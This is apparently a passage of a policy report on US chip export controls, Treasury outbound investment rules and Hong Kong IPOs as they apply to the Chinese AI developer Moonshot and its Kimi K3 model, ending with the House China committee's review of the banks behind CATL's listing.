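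On 16 November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS used its existing powers to issue a rule restricting overseas renting of chips. The rule took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also polices American investment in Chinese AI. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reported that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

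The rule requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

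A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. If the Alibaba cluster consists of 20,000 H200s, it has about 26 times the threshold amount. Renting as much computing power as K3 seems to have required is no longer legal without a licence.

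Smaller rentals are still allowed, and a company could in principle rent from several data centres that each stay under the threshold. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from another law firm, says BIS partly anticipated this by counting data centres that share work over a network as one. Separate sites would be of little use for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. They would be much more useful for answering customers' questions, since each site could run its own copy.

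A second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The licence requirement affects smuggling as well as renting, because a trader in Thailand will find it harder to get the chips.

The table shows how the law treated each route before the November rule and how it treats them now.

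| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys H200s | Legal with a licence, which BIS has considered case by case since January 2026 | No change |
| A Chinese company buys Blackwells, in China or abroad | Illegal without a licence, under a US policy of barring such sales | No change |
| A Chinese company rents foreign-owned chips abroad | Generally legal | Above 12 million TPP, the data centre or its supplier needs a licence |
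| A Chinese company rents smuggled chips | Illegal for anyone who knows about the smuggling | No change |

Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests why Lawler's bill might still matter. BIS is threatening to cut off an owner's next chips, which will not worry an owner who has no plans to buy any. Under the bill, BIS could regulate the service directly. (Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so the agency may think that it already had more power than the industry believed.)

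The February deadline also falls in the quarter when Moonshot hopes to list. If the Alibaba cluster is outside China, Moonshot may have to tell prospective investors that it could lose a substantial part of its computing power.

### Did the chip limits fail?

Constantin took K3 as proof that the chip limits had failed. According to Morrison Foerster, the limits have been meant since 2022 to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models. Development and deployment have separate hardware requirements, and Moonshot has done much better at development.

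K3 is strong evidence that the limits did not stop development. At its release, Arena.AI, a site that ranks models by users' votes, put it ahead of every other available model. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese developer to come so close to the best American models for another six months. If K3 owed some of its ability to distillation, as the White House alleges and Moonshot denies, it is weaker evidence about chips, but training a model of that size would still require a very large cluster.

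The shortage showed in deployment, when Moonshot paused subscriptions for lack of GPUs despite having a finished model and customers willing to pay for it. A developer trains a model once but has to run it for every request, so it needs more processors as sales grow. K3 is also expensive to run. Moonshot recommends spreading it across at least 64 linked processors, according to Tom's Hardware. The pause cost the company revenue that it could have spent on its next model, so the chip limits may have added to its need for the share sale.

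Whether the export controls failed also depends on what counts as failure. If Moonshot trained K3 on H200s that Alibaba had bought under licence, the US government had decided to allow it. If Alibaba had leased the chips abroad, the lease relied on a gap that officials had known about for years and closed only in November. Enforcement would have failed only if the chips were smuggled, or if Moonshot trained K3 on the GB300s that Kratsios says it acquired. More customs inspectors would help stop smuggling, but they would not have prevented the licensed purchase or the overseas lease.

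A better argument that the limits are failing is LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that Meituan, one of Moonshot's investors, released in June 2026. Meituan said it trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began. BIS wanted the controls to limit China's ability to make such chips as well as buy them, and LongCat is evidence that they are failing at both.

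The parameter count of Meituan's LongCat does not show that Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, because a developer with slower chips can still train a large model by using more of them or training for longer. LongCat would be stronger evidence if it performed as well as K3 and had cost about as much to train. Moonshot reportedly sought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although it could presumably have bought the Chinese chips that Meituan used.

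Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Gordon that Chinese laboratories are so short of computing power, capital and talent that many use what they have cautiously. Gordon adds that the limits may have helped make Chinese models cheap, because developers had to get more out of weaker hardware. That would be an awkward side effect for the US, since low prices are a major reason foreign companies use Chinese models.

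The limits seem to have slowed Moonshot's progress and made it more expensive without keeping the company far from the frontier. It is hard to say how much slower progress was. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H200 at the arithmetic used in training, so the same number of B300s would have given Moonshot at least double the training compute in the same time. It is unclear whether that would have produced a much better model or a similar one a few months earlier.

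### Jensen Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, thought the limits would be self-defeating. He told the press in May 2025, speaking of Chinese chip makers, "Export controls gave them the spirit, and government support accelerated their development" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He expected Chinese researchers to use second-best chips if they could not get the best.

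The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese developer that cannot buy chips from Nvidia buys them from Huawei instead. The sales fund Huawei's research, and the developer's engineers fix and improve the software that runs on Huawei's chips. That software matters because programmers' familiarity with Nvidia's tools is one of the main reasons customers stay with Nvidia. Once enough developers have switched, the US can no longer threaten to withhold chips that China needs, and American companies have permanently lost a large market.

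Some of this has happened. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, can run on Huawei processors, and most recent Chinese models work with locally made chips. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Gordon that the price of one Nvidia chip would buy ten from Huawei or another Chinese maker. His comparison doesn't account for how many Huawei chips it takes to do the work of one Nvidia chip.

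The usual reply is that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Beijing set up a national fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014 and would have kept subsidising the industry whatever Washington did. Huang himself gave government support much of the credit. If China was going to build the industry anyway, selling it Nvidia chips in the meantime would mostly have helped Chinese developers train better models sooner.

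Supporters of the controls can also point out that demand alone does not let Huawei make more chips, because it needs factories that can make advanced processors, and the US also restricts the machines for those factories. One of the bills in the Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, to match the American restrictions. If those restrictions work, extra orders from Chinese developers will lengthen Huawei's waiting list without increasing its output much.

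The evidence from 2026 suggests Huang was right that the limits created customers for Chinese chips, but he may have exaggerated how good a substitute those chips would be. Moonshot was still looking for Blackwells four years after the controls began, though that could well change in another four. Huang's resignation amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed does not make his argument wrong.

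### What $5 billion would buy

The Qingyang documents include a price that can be used to estimate how much hardware the largest reported figure for Moonshot's share sale would pay for. The rental of the 32 servers was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly four and a half times the going rate in the United States. The owner, Lingmeixin, took out a $30 million bank loan, which suggests a purchase price of about $940,000 a server, or more if Lingmeixin also used its own money. A server of this kind normally holds eight B300s.

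| Basis | Cost per server | Servers for $5 billion | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting at the Qingyang price | $2.03 million | about 2,470 | about 19,800 |
| Renting at the implied US price | $0.45 million | about 11,100 | about 89,000 |
| Buying, if the loan covered the full price | $0.94 million | about 5,330 | about 42,700 |

At the Qingyang price, the entire $5 billion would rent Moonshot about as many chips as it reportedly had from Alibaba, though faster ones. An American competitor could rent four and a half times as many with the same money. If the Qingyang price is typical, the export controls greatly raise the price Moonshot pays for computing power, and a bigger share sale would partly make up for it. This estimate is based on one small deal, which Moonshot says it was not part of, and the length of the rental is unknown.

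Moonshot would struggle to find 2,470 servers anyway. It would need 77 deals the size of the one in Qingyang, where a drone distributor got 32 servers from a drinks company. Nvidia says it does not support the firms involved, so buyers would have to arrange their own repairs. Buying that many servers this way would also push up the price and attract attention, and a company preparing a prospectus has particular reason to avoid a link to smuggled goods.

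Moonshot could legally spend the money on Chinese processors or, as far as the cap and BIS allowed, on licensed H200s. It could also ask a foreign data centre to apply for a licence to rent it Blackwells. The company dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells at a data centre in Indonesia in the week of the November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. It had raised $3.5 billion four months earlier, so it could have afforded the rent.

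## How US investment rules apply to Moonshot's shares

Under the Treasury's outbound investment rule, whether an American may buy Moonshot's shares depends largely on how much computing power Moonshot used to train Kimi K3 and whether the shares are already trading when the buyer receives them.

### Who and what the rule covers

In August 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14105, declaring a national emergency over countries that could exploit American investment to develop sensitive technology. He named only China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, and directed the Treasury to restrict investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The U.S. Treasury published the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), in November 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025.

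The U.S. Treasury was more concerned about the help that comes with American investment than about the money itself. A venture capital firm that buys into a start-up may advise the managers, introduce them to engineers and customers, and make other investors more willing to join. The Treasury called these advantages "intangible benefits" and argued that they often make an American investment worth more than the capital alone. The rules make an exception for listed shares because somebody who buys shares through a broker usually provides no such help.

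The rule binds "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, those companies' foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Moonshot has no duties under it. An American company must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign subsidiary it controls from making an investment the parent could not make itself.

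The restrictions apply to investments in Chinese companies that carry out certain activities, such as developing powerful AI systems. They also apply to investments in a company outside China that has a stake in such a business, if that business accounts for more than half of the company's revenue, profit or spending. The restrictions therefore covered American investments in Moonshot's offshore holding company, and moving the ownership to mainland China does not change Moonshot's status.

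The rule covers purchases of shares, rights to acquire shares, loans that give the lender a share of profits or a say in running the company, joint ventures, and some investments in foreign funds that then buy into Chinese companies. Depending on what the Chinese company does, the rule either bans the investment or requires the investor to notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing it.

The Treasury does not approve investments in advance or publish a list of the companies covered by the rule, so each investor has to work out whether a company is covered. According to the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*, the maximum civil fine was initially $368,136 or twice the value of the investment, whichever was greater. A fund that illegally bought $100 million of Moonshot's shares could therefore be fined up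 to $200 million, and the Treasury could also force it to sell the shares.

### The computing thresholds

For AI companies, the rule looks at what a system is for and how much computation went into training it. Some uses, such as mass surveillance, can trigger the ban at any size. For a general-purpose model like K3, the amount of computation is what counts, and the U.S. Treasury set these limits:

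| Training compute | American investment in the developer |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, using mainly biological sequence data | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations, but below the limits for a ban | Legal, but the investor must notify the Treasury |

An Entity List designation would make the computing estimate less important. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (January 2025) explains that an investment that would otherwise require only a notice is illegal if the Chinese company is on that list. If the Commerce Department added Moonshot to the list, American funds could not buy its unlisted shares even if K3 were below the 10²⁵ limit.

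### Whether K3 crosses the limit for a ban

One way to estimate K3's training compute is from the hardware. If the 20,000 chips in the Alibaba cluster were H200s running at 40% of their full speed, they would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic could shorten that to about a week, because the Treasury counts operations without adjusting for their precision.

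The other method uses the model itself to estimate training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text or images that the model processes). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. The estimate leaves out some smaller operations, so it tends to be slightly low.

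K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for any one token. Only these active parameters belong in the calculation, and Moonshot AI's published description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion of them. Moonshot's earlier model, K2, is a guide to the amount of training data. The company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

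| Model and amount of data | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2, as published | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| K3, with as much data as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K3, at the limit for a ban | 104 billion | 16.0 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| K3, with twice as much data as K2 | 104 billion | 31 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, K3 would fall about 3% short of the limit. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and Moonshot had already made K2.5, the model between K2 and K3, by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens.

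The calculation also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Moonshot then trained K3 further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article by genaiassembling, reports that the company created 51.2 million small virtual computers for K3 to work in during training and testing. That figure is hard to convert into operations, but work on such a scale would easily make up a 3% shortfall.

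Distillation also adds to the total. Moonshot built nine specialised "teacher" models and distilled them into the final K3, as genaiassembling explains. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs*, a developer that transfers knowledge from one model to another must count the computation used to train both. The nine teachers presumably share most of their pre-training with K3, and it would be odd to count that part ten times, but their additional training should count.

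The hardware and model estimates do not agree closely. Three months on the whole cluster would provide about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but pre-training would use that many only if Moonshot had trained K3 on nearly 100 trillion tokens. Moonshot probably used the cluster for less time, or used part of it for experiments and other models. Even so, K3 would stay below 10²⁵ only if Moonshot had used about as much data as for K2 and done very little training after pre-training. K3 therefore very probably crosses the limit, though an investor would want Moonshot's own count of operations before relying on this estimate.

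The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. If K3 did learn from Fable's outputs, the Treasury's guidance on knowledge transfer could be read to count Anthropic's training computation for Fable towards K3's total. On that reading, K3 would cross the limit however few chips Moonshot had, because Fable's training almost certainly took far more than 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury may have had in mind only developers that distil their own models, and Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation. But an American fund that believed the accusation would have a further reason to stay out of Moonshot's private funding rounds.

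K2 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the threshold for notifying the U.S. Treasury of an investment but below the threshold for a ban. Judging by K2 alone, an American fund could have bought into Moonshot in early 2025 as long as it told the Treasury. The ban would have begun to apply before K3's release in July 2026, because the Treasury counts all work before mass production as part of developing a system. Moonshot was probably well into that work when it raised money in May.

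A fixed limit also becomes easier to stay under as training methods improve. Moonshot reports that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so a developer using them could build a considerably better model with the same number of operations. A Chinese company could then build better models without American investors losing the right to buy its shares.

### The exception for listed shares

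The ban does not apply to shares that already trade on an exchange in any country or "over the counter", meaning directly between dealers, according to the U.S. Treasury regulation *Excepted transaction*. A Hong Kong listing therefore qualifies, even though Biden's order treats Hong Kong as part of the country of concern. Americans may buy any amount of these shares and do not have to notify the Treasury.

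The buyer must not receive rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". These are defensive rights, such as the power to block a sale of all the company's assets or the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage stake from shrinking. A fund that negotiated the right to appoint a director could not use the exception, even if it bought only listed shares.

IPOs were a difficult case because investors agree to buy the shares before trading starts. While the U.S. Treasury was drafting the rule, one commenter asked it to treat IPO subscriptions as purchases of listed shares. The Treasury did not change the wording, and investors spent most of 2025 unsure whether they could take part in IPOs.

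The Treasury clarified on 23 December 2025 that the exception applies if "at the time of such acquisition the equity interest is publicly traded", as quoted in the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026). The shares must be publicly traded at settlement, when they change hands, regardless of when the investor signed the agreement, according to the law firm Sidley's alert *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026).

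The Treasury also changed its position on large minority shareholders. Chinese law lets anyone with 1% of a company propose candidates for its board, and the Treasury previously regarded this as more than a standard protection. It now accepts the right to nominate a director if similar shareholders have it too. At a valuation of $50 billion, a 1% stake in Moonshot would cost $500 million, a tenth of the largest reported offering size. Under the old position, an American fund that bought that stake would have lost the exception automatically.

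The threshold depends on where a company is incorporated. It would be 2.5% for a company incorporated in Hong Kong, according to McDermott's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026), but Moonshot is preparing to list as a mainland company.

### Five ways an American could take part

The table shows how the rule applies to five American investors and banks. It assumes that training K3 took more than 10²⁵ operations and that nobody gets special rights over Moonshot.

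| US person | When it receives shares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fund in a private round before the IPO | Before listing | Illegal |
| A cornerstone investor | Normally on the day of listing | Legal if the shares are publicly traded by then |
| A bank that takes shares before trading starts | Before listing | Illegal |
| A bank that only arranges the sale | Never | Legal |
| A fund that buys the day after listing | After listing | Legal |

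If K3 were below the limit for a ban, the two illegal purchases would become legal, but the fund and the bank would have to notify the Treasury. The three cases that are already legal would need no notice either way.

#### The fund in a private round

An American fund could not have bought shares directly in the round that Moonshot opened in August 2026. It also could not have excused the purchase by saying it did not know how much compute was used to train K3, because the rule holds investors responsible for what they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". When only the company has the facts, the U.S. Treasury suggests asking it for written assurances. Those assurances do not guarantee protection, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign.

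American money can still enter a private round through a foreign fund. An American may invest up to $2 million in such a fund as a limited partner, an investor who supplies money but does not manage the fund. Anyone investing more needs a contractual promise that the fund will not use their money for investments the rule restricts. The rule also exempts money that an investor committed before 2 January 2025, even if the fund asked for it later.

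The exception for old commitments may matter for Moonshot because HSG, one of its investors, has American institutions in its dollar funds. If an American university committed money to one of those funds in 2023, and the fund called that money in 2026 to buy Moonshot's shares, the university would have broken no rule. It could not have made a new commitment of the same size for that purpose. American money could therefore have reached Moonshot legally in 2026, but this does not show that any did.

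Moonshot's reorganisation could cause trouble for any American who owns its offshore shares directly. Exchanging those shares for shares in the mainland company might count as a new acquisition, even if the original purchase was legal. The U.S. Treasury refused to make a general exception for corporate restructurings, saying it could open a loophole. The investor could ask for a national interest exemption, but the Treasury expects to grant these only in exceptional circumstances.

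#### The cornerstone investor

Cornerstone investors pay for their shares around the time of listing and normally promise to keep them for at least six months. Under the December guidance, an American investor can legally take this role if the shares are publicly traded by the time it acquires them, but Hong Kong's timetable makes it hard to say whether they would be.

Companies in Hong Kong usually set the price of an offering about two working days before trading begins and allot the shares in between. Prospectuses typically say that share certificates become valid at 8 a.m. on the listing day if the sale has gone ahead as planned. Trading opens at 9 a.m., so a cornerstone investor would own the shares for about an hour before anyone could trade them.

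A strict reading of the Treasury's wording would put that purchase outside the exception. The law firm Debevoise warns in its note *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) that an investor who receives shares before public trading may still fall under the rule. But the regulations define when an investment is completed by date rather than hour, and trading starts on the same date. Simpson Thacher expects the guidance to help cornerstone investors. McDermott agrees but notes that the Treasury did not explicitly say so.

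An investor could avoid the problem by arranging delivery after the first trade, and cornerstone agreements in Hong Kong sometimes allow delayed delivery. The agreement itself gives the investor a right to shares before they are listed, but this should cause no difficulty because the December guidance also excepts rights to acquire only publicly traded shares. Lawyers will need to plan around the timing of allotment, but it is unlikely to keep American cornerstone investors out of the offering.

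#### The bank that takes shares before trading

The U.S. Treasury has always treated a bank's purchase of unlisted shares as an investment, even when the bank intends to resell them within hours. It explained in 2024 that such a purchase gives the company capital and may improve its access to the market. The December guidance did not change this. That month Congress passed the COINS Act, which put parts of the rule into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The act makes an exception for shares that banks hold temporarily for underwriting, but the existing ban remains in force until the Treasury issues new regulations.

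The ban is less of an obstacle in Hong Kong than it would be in New York. In a typical American IPO, the banks buy the whole issue from the company and resell it. In Hong Kong, the company usually issues the shares directly to investors, and the underwriters promise to buy any that are left over. If demand for Moonshot's offering were anything like the demand for Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares, its banks would not have to buy any.

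If demand fell short, an American underwriter would face the same timing problem as a cornerstone investor. Sidley says the exception covers shares a bank takes under a standby underwriting agreement, a promise to buy unsold shares, if settlement comes after the listing. A bank that took the shares the day before the listing would break the rule. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs could presumably write a later settlement into their agreements, or leave the standby underwriting to China International Capital Corporation and Deutsche Bank.

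An American company could not avoid the rules by investing through a Hong Kong subsidiary. The subsidiary may not be a US person, but its American parent must try to stop it from making a banned investment. The rules also restrict Americans who work at the foreign banks. Deutsche Bank could buy Moonshot's unlisted shares, but a US citizen on one of its committees would have to stay out of the decision, the negotiations and the paperwork.

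#### The bank that only arranges the sale

An American bank that works on the sale but acquires no shares is not making an investment under the rule. The U.S. Treasury said in 2024 that "services ancillary to IPOs" did not need an exception, and repeated the point in December 2025. Bank of America's reported job as overall coordinator could therefore be legal, regardless of how much compute was used to train K3. Constantin's literal claim about export controls and underwriting thus also holds for these services under the outbound investment rule.

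#### The fund that buys the next day

An American pension fund, hedge fund or individual could buy Moonshot's shares on the exchange the day after the listing without notifying anyone. An American index fund could do the same if the index provider added Moonshot to the index the fund tracks.

These buyers would pay the sellers of the shares, and Moonshot would receive nothing from the trade. The company would benefit indirectly, because strong demand supports the share price, and a higher price lets a company raise more money when it next issues shares.

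### The Treasury's reasons and the case against them

While the rule was being drafted, a commenter urged the government to close what they called a "passive-index loophole", through which American index funds buy shares in Chinese technology companies. The U.S. Treasury replied that the exceptions for listed shares and investment funds were "not loopholes" and that it had deliberately left out investments unlikely to transfer intangible benefits. Such benefits include help with recruiting engineers, which a person with a few thousand Moonshot shares in a retirement account does not provide.

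The exception also limits how many people must follow the rule. The U.S. Treasury expected about 180 investors a year to file notices, most of them large and sophisticated. Without the exception, ordinary investors would have to estimate a developer's training compute before buying its shares, and their stockbrokers would probably have to do it for them.

The Treasury's reasoning fits trades between investors better than it fits an IPO. When an American cornerstone investor puts $200 million into Moonshot's offering, the company gets that money, less fees, and can spend it on researchers or computing power. The Treasury is right that the buyer may supply little besides money, but Constantin was writing about money. A rule aimed mainly at advice and connections leaves a gap in its coverage of capital.

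The gap remains after the IPO. Under the December guidance, Americans may also buy new shares from a company that is already listed, if the new shares are interchangeable with those already trading. American underwriters may take shares in these later sales too. Moonshot could raise a few billion dollars in its IPO, wait for its share price to rise, and then raise more from American funds.

Another objection uses the Treasury's own reasoning. The Treasury considered letting Americans hold up to half of a foreign fund as passive limited partners, but decided this would be too generous. It explained that a Chinese company could use its connection with a prominent American institution to gain "legitimacy and access to additional financing", even if the institution gave no advice. A cornerstone investor can lend the same kind of prestige more directly, since its name appears in the prospectus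 and other investors take it as a sign of confidence. If a famous pension fund would help Moonshot's reputation by investing through a foreign fund, it would presumably also do so by signing up publicly for the IPO.

The exemption for banks' services has a similar weakness. The Treasury wanted to keep certain benefits from Chinese developers, including access to markets and further financing, and providing that access is a large part of what a bank does in an IPO. The rule omits these services because Biden's order was about investments and a bank that collects a fee has not made one, but that distinction does not show that the services are harmless.

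The Trump administration seemed interested in closing the gap in early 2025. A White House memorandum raised the possibility of widening limits on investments in "publicly traded securities" by pension funds and university endowments, according to another alert from McDermott. But by the end of the year, the Treasury had instead made the exception easier to use.

The best defence of the exception may be that the government has a more precise way to restrict investment in listed companies. Under a separate programme, the Treasury keeps a list of companies that it links to China's military or surveillance industries, and Americans may not buy those companies' publicly traded shares. That ban applies even to purchases covered by the exception in the outbound investment rule. If officials had evidence that Moonshot belonged on the list, they could bar Americans from buying its shares without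 making every investor study every Chinese developer. But they would have to add it to the list before the offering to keep American money out of it.

### How much of the offering is open to Americans

The ban very probably applied to American funds in Moonshot's latest private rounds. That may be one reason no American firm is among the named investors, though Beijing's own barriers to foreign money would also have discouraged American funds. Constantin's claim that the US government left capital alone is much closer to the truth for the Hong Kong offering. Americans could legally buy almost all of the $5 billion in shares if they received no special rights and the shares were publicly traded when delivered.

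The rule therefore restricts the same investor much less after the listing. Before it, a large American pension fund could put at most $2 million into a foreign fund that was buying Moonshot's shares, unless the foreign fund kept the pension fund's money out of such investments or an old commitment applied. Once the shares were trading, the pension fund could buy $500 million of them without telling the Treasury.

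This difference gives Chinese developers a reason to list early, which fits The Bamboo Works' account of why they go to Hong Kong. A listing would let Moonshot approach American investors who could not legally join its latest private rounds. It is less certain that they would buy, because the Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions.

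## The American banks behind CATL's Hong Kong listing

Constantin saw Moonshot's banks as a sign that US policy leaves Wall Street free to raise money for Chinese technology companies. An earlier deal is better evidence for her point. In May 2025, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America helped CATL (Contemporary Amperex Technology Co., Limited), the world's largest battery maker, sell shares in Hong Kong, although the Pentagon had named it a Chinese military company four months before. CATL raised HK$41.0 billion (about $5.2 billion) in the world's largest IPO of the year to that point, according to MT Newswires' *JPMorgan, Bank of America CEOs Subpoenaed Over CATL IPO* (2025). A congressional committee later obtained the banks' files on the deal, so outsiders can see how the banks decided to go ahead.

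### What the 1260H list does

The Pentagon put CATL on its 1260H list, named after a section of the defence law for 2021. Congress requires the Pentagon to list Chinese companies that operate in the United States and either act for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or contribute to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian industry and research to strengthen the military. A company can be listed without ever having made a weapon. According to *Bankrolling Beijing* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's report on the CATL deal, the definition of a contributor is wide and includes companies with research links to China's industry ministry and any others that the defence secretary considers appropriate.

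The list mainly limits the Pentagon's own purchases. Since 30 June 2026 the law has generally barred it from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or companies they control, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The Pentagon also may not deal with contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). Neither restriction had taken effect when CATL sold its shares. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed also using the list in its investment rules.

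CATL was not on the Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC list), which bars Americans from buying shares in the companies on it. The outbound investment rule did not apply either, because it does not cover batteries. The committee that investigated the deal accepted that the banks had broken no US law.

### The letters and the subpoenas

The House Select Committee on China investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party and recommends policies, but it cannot ban a transaction. On 17 April 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the chief executives of JPMorgan and Bank of America demanding that they withdraw from CATL's listing. He argued that CATL's batteries could modernise China's submarines and that it had ties to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), according to the committee's *Select Committee on China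 Calls on JPMorgan and Bank of America* (2025). The XPCC is a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions for its part in repressing the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China.

In its letter to Bank of America, the House Select Committee on China (2025) called the offering exactly the kind of investment a White House memorandum was designed to block. But the sentence it quoted from the memorandum was only a promise that the United States "will establish new rules". The government had not yet written any for battery makers, so the committee was asking the banks to follow a policy that was not yet law.

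The banks went ahead with the listing. By the committee's count, reported in The Standard's *US House panel subpoenas JPMorgan, Bank of America CEOs over IPO*, Bank of America had given it ten documents by July, nine of them already public, and JPMorgan had given it one, also public. Moolenaar then subpoenaed both chief executives, with a deadline of 8 August. Bank of America said its engagement with the committee had been constructive, and JPMorgan declined to comment.

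### What the committee found in the banks' files

For *Bankrolling Beijing*, published on 21 May 2026, the House Select Committee on China examined outside investigators' reports, risk assessments, records of internal approvals, letters from the banks' lawyers and the questionnaires the banks had sent to CATL.

JPMorgan had asked CATL whether it worked with the PLA, whether its main customers, suppliers or shareholders did, whether its products had military as well as civilian uses, and how it was handling its place on the 1260H list. CATL replied each time that it had never done any military business and that the Pentagon was "clearly erroneous". Bank of America asked similar questions and got much the same reply. CATL's denial did not answer whether its products could have military uses, but JPMorgan's financial crime team reviewed the responses and did not object to the deal.

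Bank of America also commissioned a report from outside investigators. They assessed the Pentagon's decision mainly by relying on unnamed people who had played no part in it, including an Australian official who thought the US fabricated many such accusations and a Chinese provider of data on electric cars. One source understood that a classified document supported the Pentagon's decision. The investigators concluded that there was no evidence that CATL took part in military-civil fusion. The committee criticises the banks for trusting a company over their own government. The sources were certainly poor, but a bank cannot check a case that the government keeps secret.

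CATL had also told the banks it would take "necessary legal action" against the designation. Fifteen months after the designation, it had not sued, though its co-chairman, Pan Jian, had twice travelled to the United States to argue for the company's removal from the list. The committee found no sign that either bank had asked for proof of a legal challenge. However, most of those fifteen months came after the IPO, so CATL's failure to sue is weak evidence of what the banks should have concluded in May 2025.

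The findings on forced labour are more damaging. JPMorgan asked for CATL's complete supply-chain audits, CATL refused, citing confidentiality, and JPMorgan carried on. Bank of America's team read a random sample of audit reports on site. The bank's own investigators had found that several of CATL's second-tier suppliers had documented partnerships with the XPCC. The bank still decided that CATL's links to forced labour were not credible, noting that the investigators had found no direct involvement by the company.

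The committee's staff also searched public records for military ties and found that a CATL subsidiary had posted on its website a certificate registering it as a PLA equipment contractor, and that CATL owned 2.48% of a shipyard that builds naval vessels. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a claim that CATL has never done anything connected with the military. Other examples are much weaker, such as CATL batteries in a city bus made by a listed company, or a 5G network that China Mobile installed in CATL's factories. The committee concedes that no single example is conclusive.

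Most large Chinese companies would have military links by the committee's weaker standard. China Mobile, whose parent is on both the Pentagon's and the Treasury's lists, has also invested in Moonshot.

When the files contained no follow-up question, the committee's staff assumed the bank had not asked one. That assumption may be wrong, because the bankers also questioned CATL in calls and may not have written everything down.

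### How the banks and CATL replied

JPMorgan told Fox News that CATL had lawful partnerships with American companies, including carmakers, and that the Pentagon's designation mainly concerned military procurement. Ford, for instance, is building a $3 billion battery plant in Michigan that will use technology licensed from CATL. Bank of America said it had obeyed the law, made appropriate checks and given the committee a good deal of information about them. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had defended the deal in May 2025: "If we thought it was wrong, we wouldn't do it." CATL denied any military activity when the subpoenas went out.

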